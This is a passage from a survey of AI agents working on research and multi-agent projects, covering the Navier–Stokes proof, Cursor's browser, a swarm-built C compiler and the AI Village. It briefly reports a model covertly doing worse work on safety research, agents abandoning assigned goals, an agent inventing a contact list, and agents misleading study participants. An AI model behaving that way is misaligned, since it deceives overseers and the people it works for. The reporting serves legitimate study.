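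The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents also handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing almost every technical fault themselves. They failed when early results disappointed them. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration, but after five hours it had seen some positive results from its first method and stopped considering the others. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly because of small artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach would work. Its human reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

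Both agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh subagent, but neither did, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold repeated most of these failures, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for developing its chosen solution.

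In the same month, Chen and colleagues reported that Opus 4.8 had improved its methods steadily for up to two days. The tasks differ in many ways, but the kind of feedback probably helps explain much of the difference in results. An agent can see from a leaderboard that one method is better than another. If its paper is rated "weak reject", it learns that the work isn't good enough, but it still has to decide whether to repair the paper or abandon the approach.

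The CRUX results are limited because the experiment covered only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The instructions required a paper, so an agent couldn't report that it had failed to find an answer. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The experiment did not include any models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

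Agents can also run into problems when they choose the question themselves. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent system whose developers told it to find an open problem in mathematics, quantum information or theoretical computer science, and to improve on the best known result. The problem had to be one where a program could check the answer exactly. The first run, in October 2026, took 1 hour 42 minutes, cost $9.86 and produced nothing new. The system had chosen a problem on which many other agents were working, and they had raised the public record from 216 to 223 in five weeks. It took its target of 215 from a paper published earlier that year, so rediscovering a publicly available solution would have looked like a new record.

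### Judgment or volume

Researchers call the ability to recognize promising work "research taste". The success of the April agents led Wen and colleagues to ask whether "we need taste or just diversity". If taste means choosing directions that turn out well, they argue, then many varied experiments that each use few resources may find the same directions without it. A simple idea can work better than an elegant one, and an agent that tests both doesn't have to predict which will. Anthropic also suggests that running a large number of experiments might compensate for a lack of taste, which would make evaluation the main bottleneck.

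The argument depends on how common good directions are. If a team tries nine independent directions that each have a 20% chance of working, it succeeds about 87% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, it succeeds less than 9% of the time. A team with good enough judgment to find nine directions with a 10% chance each would raise that to 61%. It could also reach about the same rate by running about ten times as many experiments, if they needed few resources and it had a trustworthy test for success. OpenAI met those conditions and had about 10,000 agents when it worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. The CRUX agents had neither a trustworthy test nor a good sense of how much evidence they needed before dropping an idea.

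One part of taste has improved quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured experiment design separately from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent writes the code. The paper compared models with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight AI research problems, using 24 experts in all. If the expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

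Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Multipliers had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. When the researchers ignored computing time and compared only final scores, the doubling time was 14.6 months. The recent acceleration therefore comes from agents reaching good results sooner rather than getting much better results.

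Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the visible score from four of the tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the human experts had worked with the score. Both models recognized that they needed a measure of progress, and in almost every run they built their own test sets. The newer model, Opus 5, was better at this. It often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

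In a sample of 540 final submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found none with a truly new component. They found none among the human experts' submissions either, so the result reflects the tasks more than a weakness of AI. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, and an agent that can't tell a real gain from luck will change its priorities for bad reasons. The model also bundled several training runs together, which made it slower to abandon an idea partway through.

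TasteVal fixes the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one. Models had more freedom in Kanke's experiments, where they received seven recent papers without a summary or suggested direction. Each agent or team proposed five small experiments and ranked them, and separate agents then ran them all. AI auditors considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but reviewers judged only 73 of those to be non-obvious ideas that went beyond the original paper.

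An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment it had listed first matched about as often, so the ranking added little. Agents usually listed obvious experiments first and then ranked them near the top. Kanke included no human comparison. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

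Comparisons with human judgment are less favourable to the models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the paper estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. But *TASTE* uses these pairs because people held strong and similar opinions about them. Before discussing the proposals with one another, the experts agreed only 53% of the time. If experts rarely agree, it is hard to define the judgment that a model lacks.

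*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. On a measure of how well the ideas matched, the proposals scored 18% of what the human papers scored when compared with each other. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as the human researchers, but seldom the same concrete approach. Making the groups of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap.

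Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them, since an agent whose proposal doesn't match human work might have seen an opportunity that people missed. The proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings. However, several of the models were small or more than a year old, so the 18% is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

Developers may be able to train some of this judgment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of research ideas, labeled by which did better on a benchmark, and an eight-billion-parameter model trained to predict the winner. Such training requires both ideas to target the same benchmark, so it can't teach a model whether that benchmark is worth pursuing. An agent may also choose a poor direction deliberately,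 since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

Kanke proposes a more direct test, in which an agent divides a fixed budget among its own experiments and can change the division after the first results. Human researchers would receive the same budget for comparison.

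## Large teams of agents on one ambitious project

In September 2026, OpenAI ran something like Kanke's proposed budget test with thousands of agents, except that people made the decisions. They assigned the agents to several famous problems, then moved most of the effort to the one that looked most promising.

Most of what is known about teams of this size comes from the developers who ran them. They describe single successful runs with no comparison group, so nobody can say how the work would have gone with fewer agents or less guidance. But their accounts are detailed enough to separate many of the decisions people made from those they left to the agents.

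### The Navier–Stokes effort, step by step

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth could reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, including this one. The official problem has four versions. A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down under a smooth outside force.

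OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, the company's researchers heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. They were training a new model, much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and decided to try it on all the prize problems that were still open, along with a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and exchanged messages within them.

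The researchers gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others. Proving that every flow stays smooth is very different work from constructing one that doesn't, so a mathematician working alone would probably have to choose one, but OpenAI had enough agents to pursue both.

It also gave the agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. This unexpected result convinced the researchers that Navier–Stokes was now the best prospect, so they moved agents from the other prize problems to it and gave them the Euler result to build on. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

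Because parallel agents tend to settle on the same idea, the researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. It had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, around 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

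The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, while solving the problem. If 10,000 agents had sent equal numbers of messages, each would have sent about 270. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

People therefore chose the highest-level direction and reprioritized when the Euler result came in. The agents' success prompted that change, but the agents did not decide to drop the other problems.

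### The mathematics the agents worked out

The agents still had to turn a one-sentence question into a workable line of attack. The equation shows why this was difficult:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* − *ν*∆*u* + ∇*p*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* the outside force. One can easily write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to define the force that would drive it. But this force usually becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. The agents needed a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

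Their solution, in *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, runs to more than 160 pages. It starts with a vortex that spirals inward, getting narrower and faster. The core of the vortex satisfies the main part of the equations, but joining it to the calmer fluid outside leaves a mismatch in the ring between them. An outside force would have to be infinite to make up for the mismatch. The proof therefore adds rapid pulses in the ring, which draw energy from the surrounding flow and carry momentum to where it is missing. Further corrections remove the smaller errors that remain, and a last step confines the flow to a limited region.

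This resembles the means-ends analysis of the General Problem Solver, in which each remaining difference becomes the next subgoal. However, the parts of this proof also constrain one another. The pulses can grow only if neighbouring layers of fluid move at sufficiently different speeds. In a perfectly symmetrical core, the speeds would be too similar near the middle plane, so the core has to be slightly lopsided. Designing the core properly therefore required knowing the conditions under which the pulses grow.

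The proof is strong evidence that agents can decompose an extremely hard problem once they have it, but it shows little about how they did so, because a finished proof doesn't record the order of discovery. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the mathematics, whether some of them directed others, or which approaches failed. It also doesn't include the prompts or identify which ideas the winning group got from elsewhere.

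That last omission makes it hard to judge how much people contributed. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts comparing the staff's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". OpenAI says the new prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If Codex also chose which results to pass on, a scaffold could do the same job without people, but if the researchers chose them, they supplied some of the mathematical judgment.

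According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote on 3 September, before the announcement, that a company might run the whole search internally and keep the process secret, solving the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics.

Some of the direction came from people outside OpenAI. Quanta Magazine reports that the result relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines infinitely many well-behaved layers into a flow that breaks down. They had already used it on a version of the Euler equations, but the force it required was not smooth. Anyone who knew their work would have known that the remaining obstacle was making the force smooth. The proof's summary of earlier research doesn't mention the pair, so it is unclear how much the agents took from them.

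The rumour may have helped too, because it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Credit for the result is disputed because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's tools for related work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from that work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

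### Planners and workers at Cursor

In January 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor published the results of using agents to build a web browser, FastRender, from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes hundreds of agents writing over a million lines of code in close to a week. Lin later said in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the project peaked at about 2,000 agents spread over several machines. It used trillions of tokens, but Lin doesn't state the cost.

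Lin's first team had no leader. Each agent looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To prevent clashes, an agent had to lock the file while using it, but agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks made the system more reliable, but the agents, free to choose their own tasks, made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts. None took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

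Cursor then separated planning from doing, which took several attempts. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes one version in which a planner set out the work in advance and the system couldn't adjust quickly when problems came up. In another, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and combined the results. It would stop at random, refuse to hand out more than a few narrow tasks, or declare the project finished too early.

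In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole objective and writes no code. It can give part of the objective to a subplanner, which can divide it further. Each worker completes one task and sends the planner a report that includes any concerns or discoveries, so the planner can change its subgoals as results arrive.

People could stop a run once it had started but not steer it, so they gave direction before and between runs. They split the browser into several streams of work, such as page styling, and gave each stream its own instructions and machine. They also kept rewriting the instructions. The first set told the agents to implement web standards and fix bugs, which led them deep into features that few websites use. The agents also neglected speed until the instructions mentioned it and Cursor enforced time limits. Lin blames the initial specification for an early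 version whose structure could never have supported a full browser.

Even the scope of the planners' plans depended on how their instructions were worded. They produced only a few tasks when told to generate "many tasks", but planned much more broadly when told to "Generate 20-100 tasks".

The agents made sensible decisions of their own within these limits. One turned JavaScript off while others were still building the part of the browser that runs it. Another needed a JavaScript engine before the team's own was ready, so it temporarily used an existing one. A human programmer might easily have chosen the same subgoal. Using an existing engine went against the aim of building everything from scratch, but Lin hadn't told the agents which parts they had to write themselves.

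At first, it was unclear whether the browser worked. Two days after the announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that compiling the code produced 34 errors, and could not find a version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor fixed the problem within days, according to Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In the interview demonstration, FastRender was slow but usable when loading Wikipedia and CNN.

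The broken versions resulted partly from Cursor's decision to allow small errors and rely on other agents to repair them soon afterwards. Earlier, when Lin required every change to be correct, one small error could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady under the new approach, but concedes that a release would need a final round of repairs.

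Later in January, embedding-shapes built a basic browser in three days by steering a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender. Cursor was attempting much more with FastRender, and wanted to test its scaffold rather than produce an efficient browser. Still, the contrast suggests that a person who knows what to leave out can save agents a lot of work.

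### Sixteen agents stuck on one problem

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes a smaller team with no planner. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux for three kinds of processor.

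Carlini specified the product, including some features of its design, and told each agent to break the problem into small pieces and work out what to do next. An agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the system for sharing code made the second choose another. Carlini reports that the agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem.

This is close to the arrangement that had failed at Cursor. One difference is that Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so they didn't have to wait for a shared one. The tests may have mattered more. While the compiler was still failing many separate tests, each failure was a ready-made subgoal with a clear end, and an agent could choose almost any of them without thinking much about the whole project.

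The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was one giant task instead of hundreds of small ones. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

Carlini solved this by redesigning the test so that GCC, an established C compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had probably compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC and run again to narrow down the source of the fault. If one file out of 1,000 were faulty, halving the group each time would find it in about ten rounds. Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files.

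The agents still found and fixed the bugs, but Carlini recognized that they were all doing the same work and found a way to divide it. He also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter tests that blocked such changes. The title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is about right. No one had to guide the individual sessions, but Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that guided them all.

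### Letting a swarm choose where to look

Neither software project had a control group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It reports the results of two ways of organizing agents running Claude Mythos Preview to search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects.

In one arrangement, people assigned each agent a fixed section of the projects' core code, and the agents worked independently. In the other, 45 agents received identical instructions and could look anywhere. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and built their own tools, and some began to specialize in particular kinds of flaws. A separate agent decided which of the group's findings were valid and new.

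| | Agents with fixed areas | Coordinating swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Assigned parts of the core code | Wherever they chose |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Found by both | 12 | 12 |

The swarm found more than twelve times as many flaws as the other agents but used about four times as many tokens. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the other agents had not been looking. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two arrangements seemed to find about the same number per token. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search rather than from searching the same places better.

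That freedom had a drawback, since the agents with fixed areas found nine flaws that the much larger effort missed. A swarm that searches where flaws are easiest to find will find many, but it can miss areas where someone particularly wants assurance. A count also gives a flaw in a neglected part of the code the same weight as one in the core. People who care about coverage may still want to assign some areas themselves.

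Anthropic also had swarms build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, this time varying the amount of human direction. It told the agents to form teams in one prompt, specified which teams to form in a second, and put one agent in charge as chief executive in a third. All three prompts led to bad games, with incomprehensible controls and a steep learning curve. Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in game design and still need a lot of human direction.

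The agents also had trouble with shared work. In the search for flaws, one agent's oversight didn't ruin another's findings, but in the game each part depended on others. Swarms running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced many conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Agents in the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 swarms both shared files extensively and got most of their changes accepted, but their games were still poor.

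When Anthropic gave agents an even broader objective, to create something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing rays of light, both favourites among programmers. The agents could talk to one another, but they didn't divide the possible projects among themselves.

### What an automatic check contributes

Agents can choose their own subgoals at little risk to the final result if their work can be reliably checked. A mathematician doesn't have to trust 10,000 agents to choose good directions if Lean will reject any invalid proof. Bad directions still waste time and money.

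The check has to be very reliable, especially when agents make many attempts. Suppose 1% of a team's attempts are correct, and the check accepts every correct attempt but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. The proportion of accepted attempts that are correct is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*f*)

If *f* is zero, every accepted attempt is correct. If *f* is 1%, about half are correct, and if *f* is 10%, only 9% are. Carlini reached the same conclusion in practice, warning that the verifier must be "nearly perfect" or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

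The projects differ in which decisions their checks could make easier, and in who made the rest.

| Project | Main check | A decision it left open | Who made that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Lean | Which problem deserved the most effort | People |
| C compiler | Test suites, then comparison with GCC | How to divide up the Linux kernel | A person |
| Browser | Web standards, the programming language's compiler, reference images | Which features mattered most | The agents, then people rewriting the instructions |
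| Search for flaws | Review by other agents | Where to look | The swarm, or people in the comparison group |
| Fantasy game | No clear test of quality | What would make the game good | The agents, unsuccessfully |

The compiler's tests guided the agents most closely, giving them their next subgoals by exposing errors and then confirming each repair. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't judge whether a partial idea is worth pursuing. In OpenAI's account, the full translation into Lean came after the agents had found their proof. The Navier–Stokes agents had code available and may have tested smaller steps, but they probably relied more on their own judgment than the compiler agents did. Their result is therefore better evidence than the compiler that agents can recognize progress without a running score, although the insights passed between groups may have helped.

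The agents building FastRender had plenty of feedback but still went in the wrong direction. Checking each feature separately could show that an agent had implemented it correctly, but not whether it was worth building, because web standards describe rarely used features as carefully as common ones.

Even a good check covers only what its designers put into it. Quanta Magazine points out that someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produced with every optimization turned on ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with none. It also couldn't generate code small enough for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it used GCC for that part. Carlini calls this cheating, and a test that checked only whether Linux started would have missed it.

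### The comparison with human teams

One could reply that human teams also need managers and tests. Nobody expects programmers to write a compiler without a specification, and mathematicians get ideas from colleagues and hear rumours about which problems are ready to be solved. If people normally rely on such help, it seems unfair to count it against agents.

The reply is right that guidance doesn't make the work any less the agents' own. Agents can also do some managing, as Cursor's planners did when they divided up tasks and responded to reports. But a human team usually designs many of its own tests and notices when its way of working has failed. If sixteen programmers had all spent a day on the same bug, one of them would probably have suggested splitting up the work. Carlini's agents didn't, and Carlini had to split it up for them. The agents had few ways to suggest this themselves,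 because the scaffold let them communicate only through the shared files and had no process for managing high-level goals. A better scaffold or a newer model might have avoided the problem.

For forecasts about automation, how much human time a project still needs matters more than whether agents deserve the credit. At Cursor, people rewrote instructions between runs, and at Anthropic, one person kept improving the tests. That is very little labour for a million lines of code or a working compiler. But the projects still needed those people to recognize when the agents were making progress on the wrong thing, or no progress at all.

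The choice of which projects to publish makes success look more common than it is. OpenAI tried all the open prize problems and a few others, and its announcement describes solutions to Navier–Stokes and Euler. The announcement doesn't report how far the agents got on the remaining problems, though OpenAI cut some of those attempts short when it moved the agents. Companies have even less reason to describe large, expensive teams of agents that produced nothing. According to The Dreamers, Tao has asked for access to the process behind successful attempts and also to failed attempts, which would show where a method stops working.

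Carlini's project is less open to this objection, because he tested the whole Claude 4 series on the same task. The earliest models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. These repeated attempts are better evidence of progress than a single success. They don't show how much of the progress came from the models and how much from improvements to the tests and scaffold. Finding that out would require running the old models again with the new tests.

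## Field experiments with open-ended goals

Anthropic's swarms had no clear test of whether their fantasy game was good, and most goals in the AI Village also lack one. AI Digest, a charity that studies what AI systems can do, has run the Village since April 2025, and anyone can watch. The agents work on the ordinary internet, where forms are confusing and strangers ignore their emails. This makes their situation closer than the compiler agents' to that of an employee with a vague assignment and an absent manager.

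### How the Village works

Nearly every agent in the AI Village runs on a different model. Each has its own computer, email account and internet access, and they share a group chat. According to Adam Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (AI Digest, June 2026), each prompt contains the current goal, the agent's own memory, recent events and the latest screenshot. Each click, command or chat message counts as one action.

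After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write notes on whatever it may need later. The agent then starts a new session in which it can see its notes but not the events themselves. When the notes get too long, the agent condenses them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so the oldest agents have been relying on their own summaries for more than a year.

The Village began with four agents working two hours each weekday. By the summer of 2026 it had 27, and they now work eight hours a day. Staff announce a new goal in the chat, usually every Monday, though some early goals lasted a month or more. In June 2026, when the agents ran for 20 hours a week, staff sent perhaps one to four further messages a week, most of them about technical faults or reasonable misunderstandings. If the agents wander far from the goal, staff sometimes correct them and sometimes wait to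 see what happens.

### Results before and after the chat closed

At first, any viewer could post in the agents' chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and occasionally tricked them. AI Digest later closed the chat to the public, but its accounts differ on when. According to a review of 2025 on the AI Village blog, the chat closed partway through a merchandise contest that began in late June, while Binksmith writes that viewers could post until August.

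In 2025 AI Digest set 16 goals for 19 models. These five show how the human part changed.

| Goal in 2025 | Result | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity (April–May) | $1,984 | Viewers advised the agents and were the main source of donations |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people (May–June) | 23 people came to a park | Viewers took part in the chat |
| Run an experiment on human subjects (September) | 39 of the 126 responses needed | Chat closed, but staff stopped agents from misleading participants |
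| Reduce global poverty (October) | A web tool for checking eligibility for benefits, with no known effect on poverty | Chat closed |
| Build a following on Substack (autumn) | 98 subscribers in a week for the best blog | Chat closed, but viewers often served as the audience |

The agents in the autumn did more by themselves than those in the spring, but their experiment couldn't answer the question they had set. They wanted to learn how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They wrote the study, recruited 39 people and collected their answers, then discovered that they had never put the experimental conditions in place, so they had no control condition. Staff also had to step in over what the agents were telling participants about payment and approval by an ethics board.

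In April 2026, AI Digest repeated the charity goal with much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier $1,984. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, partly because viewers could no longer join in the chat. An AI-run fundraiser had also lost some of its novelty. The two totals therefore probably reflect the audience more than the agents' planning, so they can't show that planning got worse. They do suggest that the earlier total was weak evidence of the agents' planning.

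People continued to give direction after losing access to the chat. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, one supporter of the 2026 campaign told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The supporter also suggested building a game and pointed out that the automatic thank-you notes were misleading. The agents quickly acted on this advice.

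### Where the plans went wrong

OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. In August 2025, when the goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week, AI Digest's timeline records that o3 spent the week searching its browser history for a spreadsheet. The instruction was easy to understand, but o3 kept putting a subgoal of its own ahead of it. Later OpenAI models sometimes did the same. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, the GPT agents turned to forming an infrastructure team for the election.

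Other agents kept to the goal but read it too literally. Gemini 3 Pro emptied an inbox by archiving every email at once. In a chess tournament between agents, only those that let a chess program choose their moves won by checkmate.

*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), an outside observer's account of the Village, describes the clearest failure of decomposition. Staff had given the agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, which Gemini 2.5 Pro sensibly reduced to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised one another's ideas and added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule spanning 24 time zones, while o3 drew up a flowchart for the data. This took about five minutes, and the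 project failed because it had become too complex.

Each addition made sense given the one before. A worldwide hunt needs locations, the locations have to be recorded, and the records have to be stored somewhere. In means-ends analysis, a subgoal removes an obstacle to a fixed objective, but these agents kept enlarging the objective, and each time they created new obstacles to plan for. None of them compared the size of the plan with what a handful of agents could run.

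In the 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents' main weakness was choosing what to work on. They worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they published receipts, linked to official donation pages and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." Making the campaign checkable was a good idea, but Kozobarich found that the agents put more effort into building and promoting these checks than into reaching people who might give.

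The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The Village's rules may have encouraged this. Agents need staff permission to contact people who haven't written to them first, but not to contact other AIs. During the campaign, AI Digest introduced a tool for requesting this permission, and a fault in it lost a day's worth of requests. A human fundraiser under the same rules might also have struggled, but would probably have noticed sooner that other AI agents weren't going to donate.

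Many agents struggled to reprioritize because they misjudged why something had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place, and it concluded that the software was broken. An agent that blames the software rather than its own clicking will look for a workaround or write a bug report instead of trying the click again, and the Village agents wrote many bug reports. When these reports were checked in September 2025, 48% of the faults could not be reproduced.

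Staff sometimes changed the agents' priorities. In July 2025 the agents had to design a benchmark for open-ended work and test themselves on it. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* reports that they spent ten days writing and editing documents, until Binksmith sent a message asking to see them "doing stuff". Claude Opus 4 immediately began building prototypes. The message added little human labour to the project, but it changed what the agents did for the remaining two weeks.

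### Knowing when to stop

The agents sometimes quit too early and sometimes continued too long, and both could happen on the same goal. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a series of broken sessions, promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. When one agent announced that it was finishing, others often did the same. AI Digest eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents, so part of their persistence now comes from the scaffold.

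Late 2025 models stayed on task longer than earlier ones, but AI Digest found that their effectiveness often fell once they had done the most obvious tasks. In a fundraiser, these are building the page, posting the link and telling everyone the agent knows. The agent then has to think of something new or recognize that more work isn't worthwhile. In the 2026 campaign, GPT-5.4 instead monitored the Village by repeatedly searching its history. Tekofsky compares this to refreshing a mailbox to avoid getting new work.

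More output can also hide a lack of progress. Kozobarich recounts an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. They noted the danger of getting bogged down in process but carried on as before.

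### Memory and shared mistakes

An agent in the Village knows its past mainly through its own notes, and it can lose information each time it rewrites them. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never post again. Losing a caveat can be worse than losing a fact. Suppose an agent writes that a fault is probably fixed but untested, and later shortens this to "fixed". In future sessions, it will build on the repair without checking it. Even a small chance of losing the caveat in each rewrite adds up over many rewrites, as the chance of a mistake does over the steps of a long plan.

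Agents can also change what a note means when they rewrite it. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents were talking in circles on a social network for AIs, and it sensibly noted which threads to avoid. When it compressed its memory, it turned this note into a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". The older Gemini 2.5 Pro developed a lasting belief that something hostile was operating through its computer. By July 2026, after running for more than 1,427 hours, it had written a manifesto about this. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how staff asked the other agents to talk it out of this belief.

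Keeping more records doesn't help if nobody reads them. The agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't show them the guides, and they recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms, but many of the memories in it were distorted or missing.

When agents work in a group, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. While planning the 2025 event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents agreed that it existed, and each wasted more than eight hours on it. During the poverty project, the charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection of the agents' benefits tool. The agents recorded this as a sign of interest and made a note to mention it in future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more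 than 100 million people.

Newer models made a milder mistake of this kind about their own measure of success. For weeks in 2026, the agents believed that the first fundraiser had raised $232, a number they had seen on one agent's page, and they celebrated beating it. Staff eventually told them the real total was almost $2,000. Until then, the agents had too little reason to question their approach.

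The agents usually accept such corrections, but they sometimes trust their shared records over what people tell them. They once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When staff explained this, the agents treated the explanation as gaslighting, because their logs showed that they had been searching for it. Kozobarich also cites a controlled experiment on what its researchers call the Mandela effect, in which agents joined discussions where others presented persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The agents later recalled the false version as true. This result makes it less likely that the Village's shared errors were peculiar to its scaffold.

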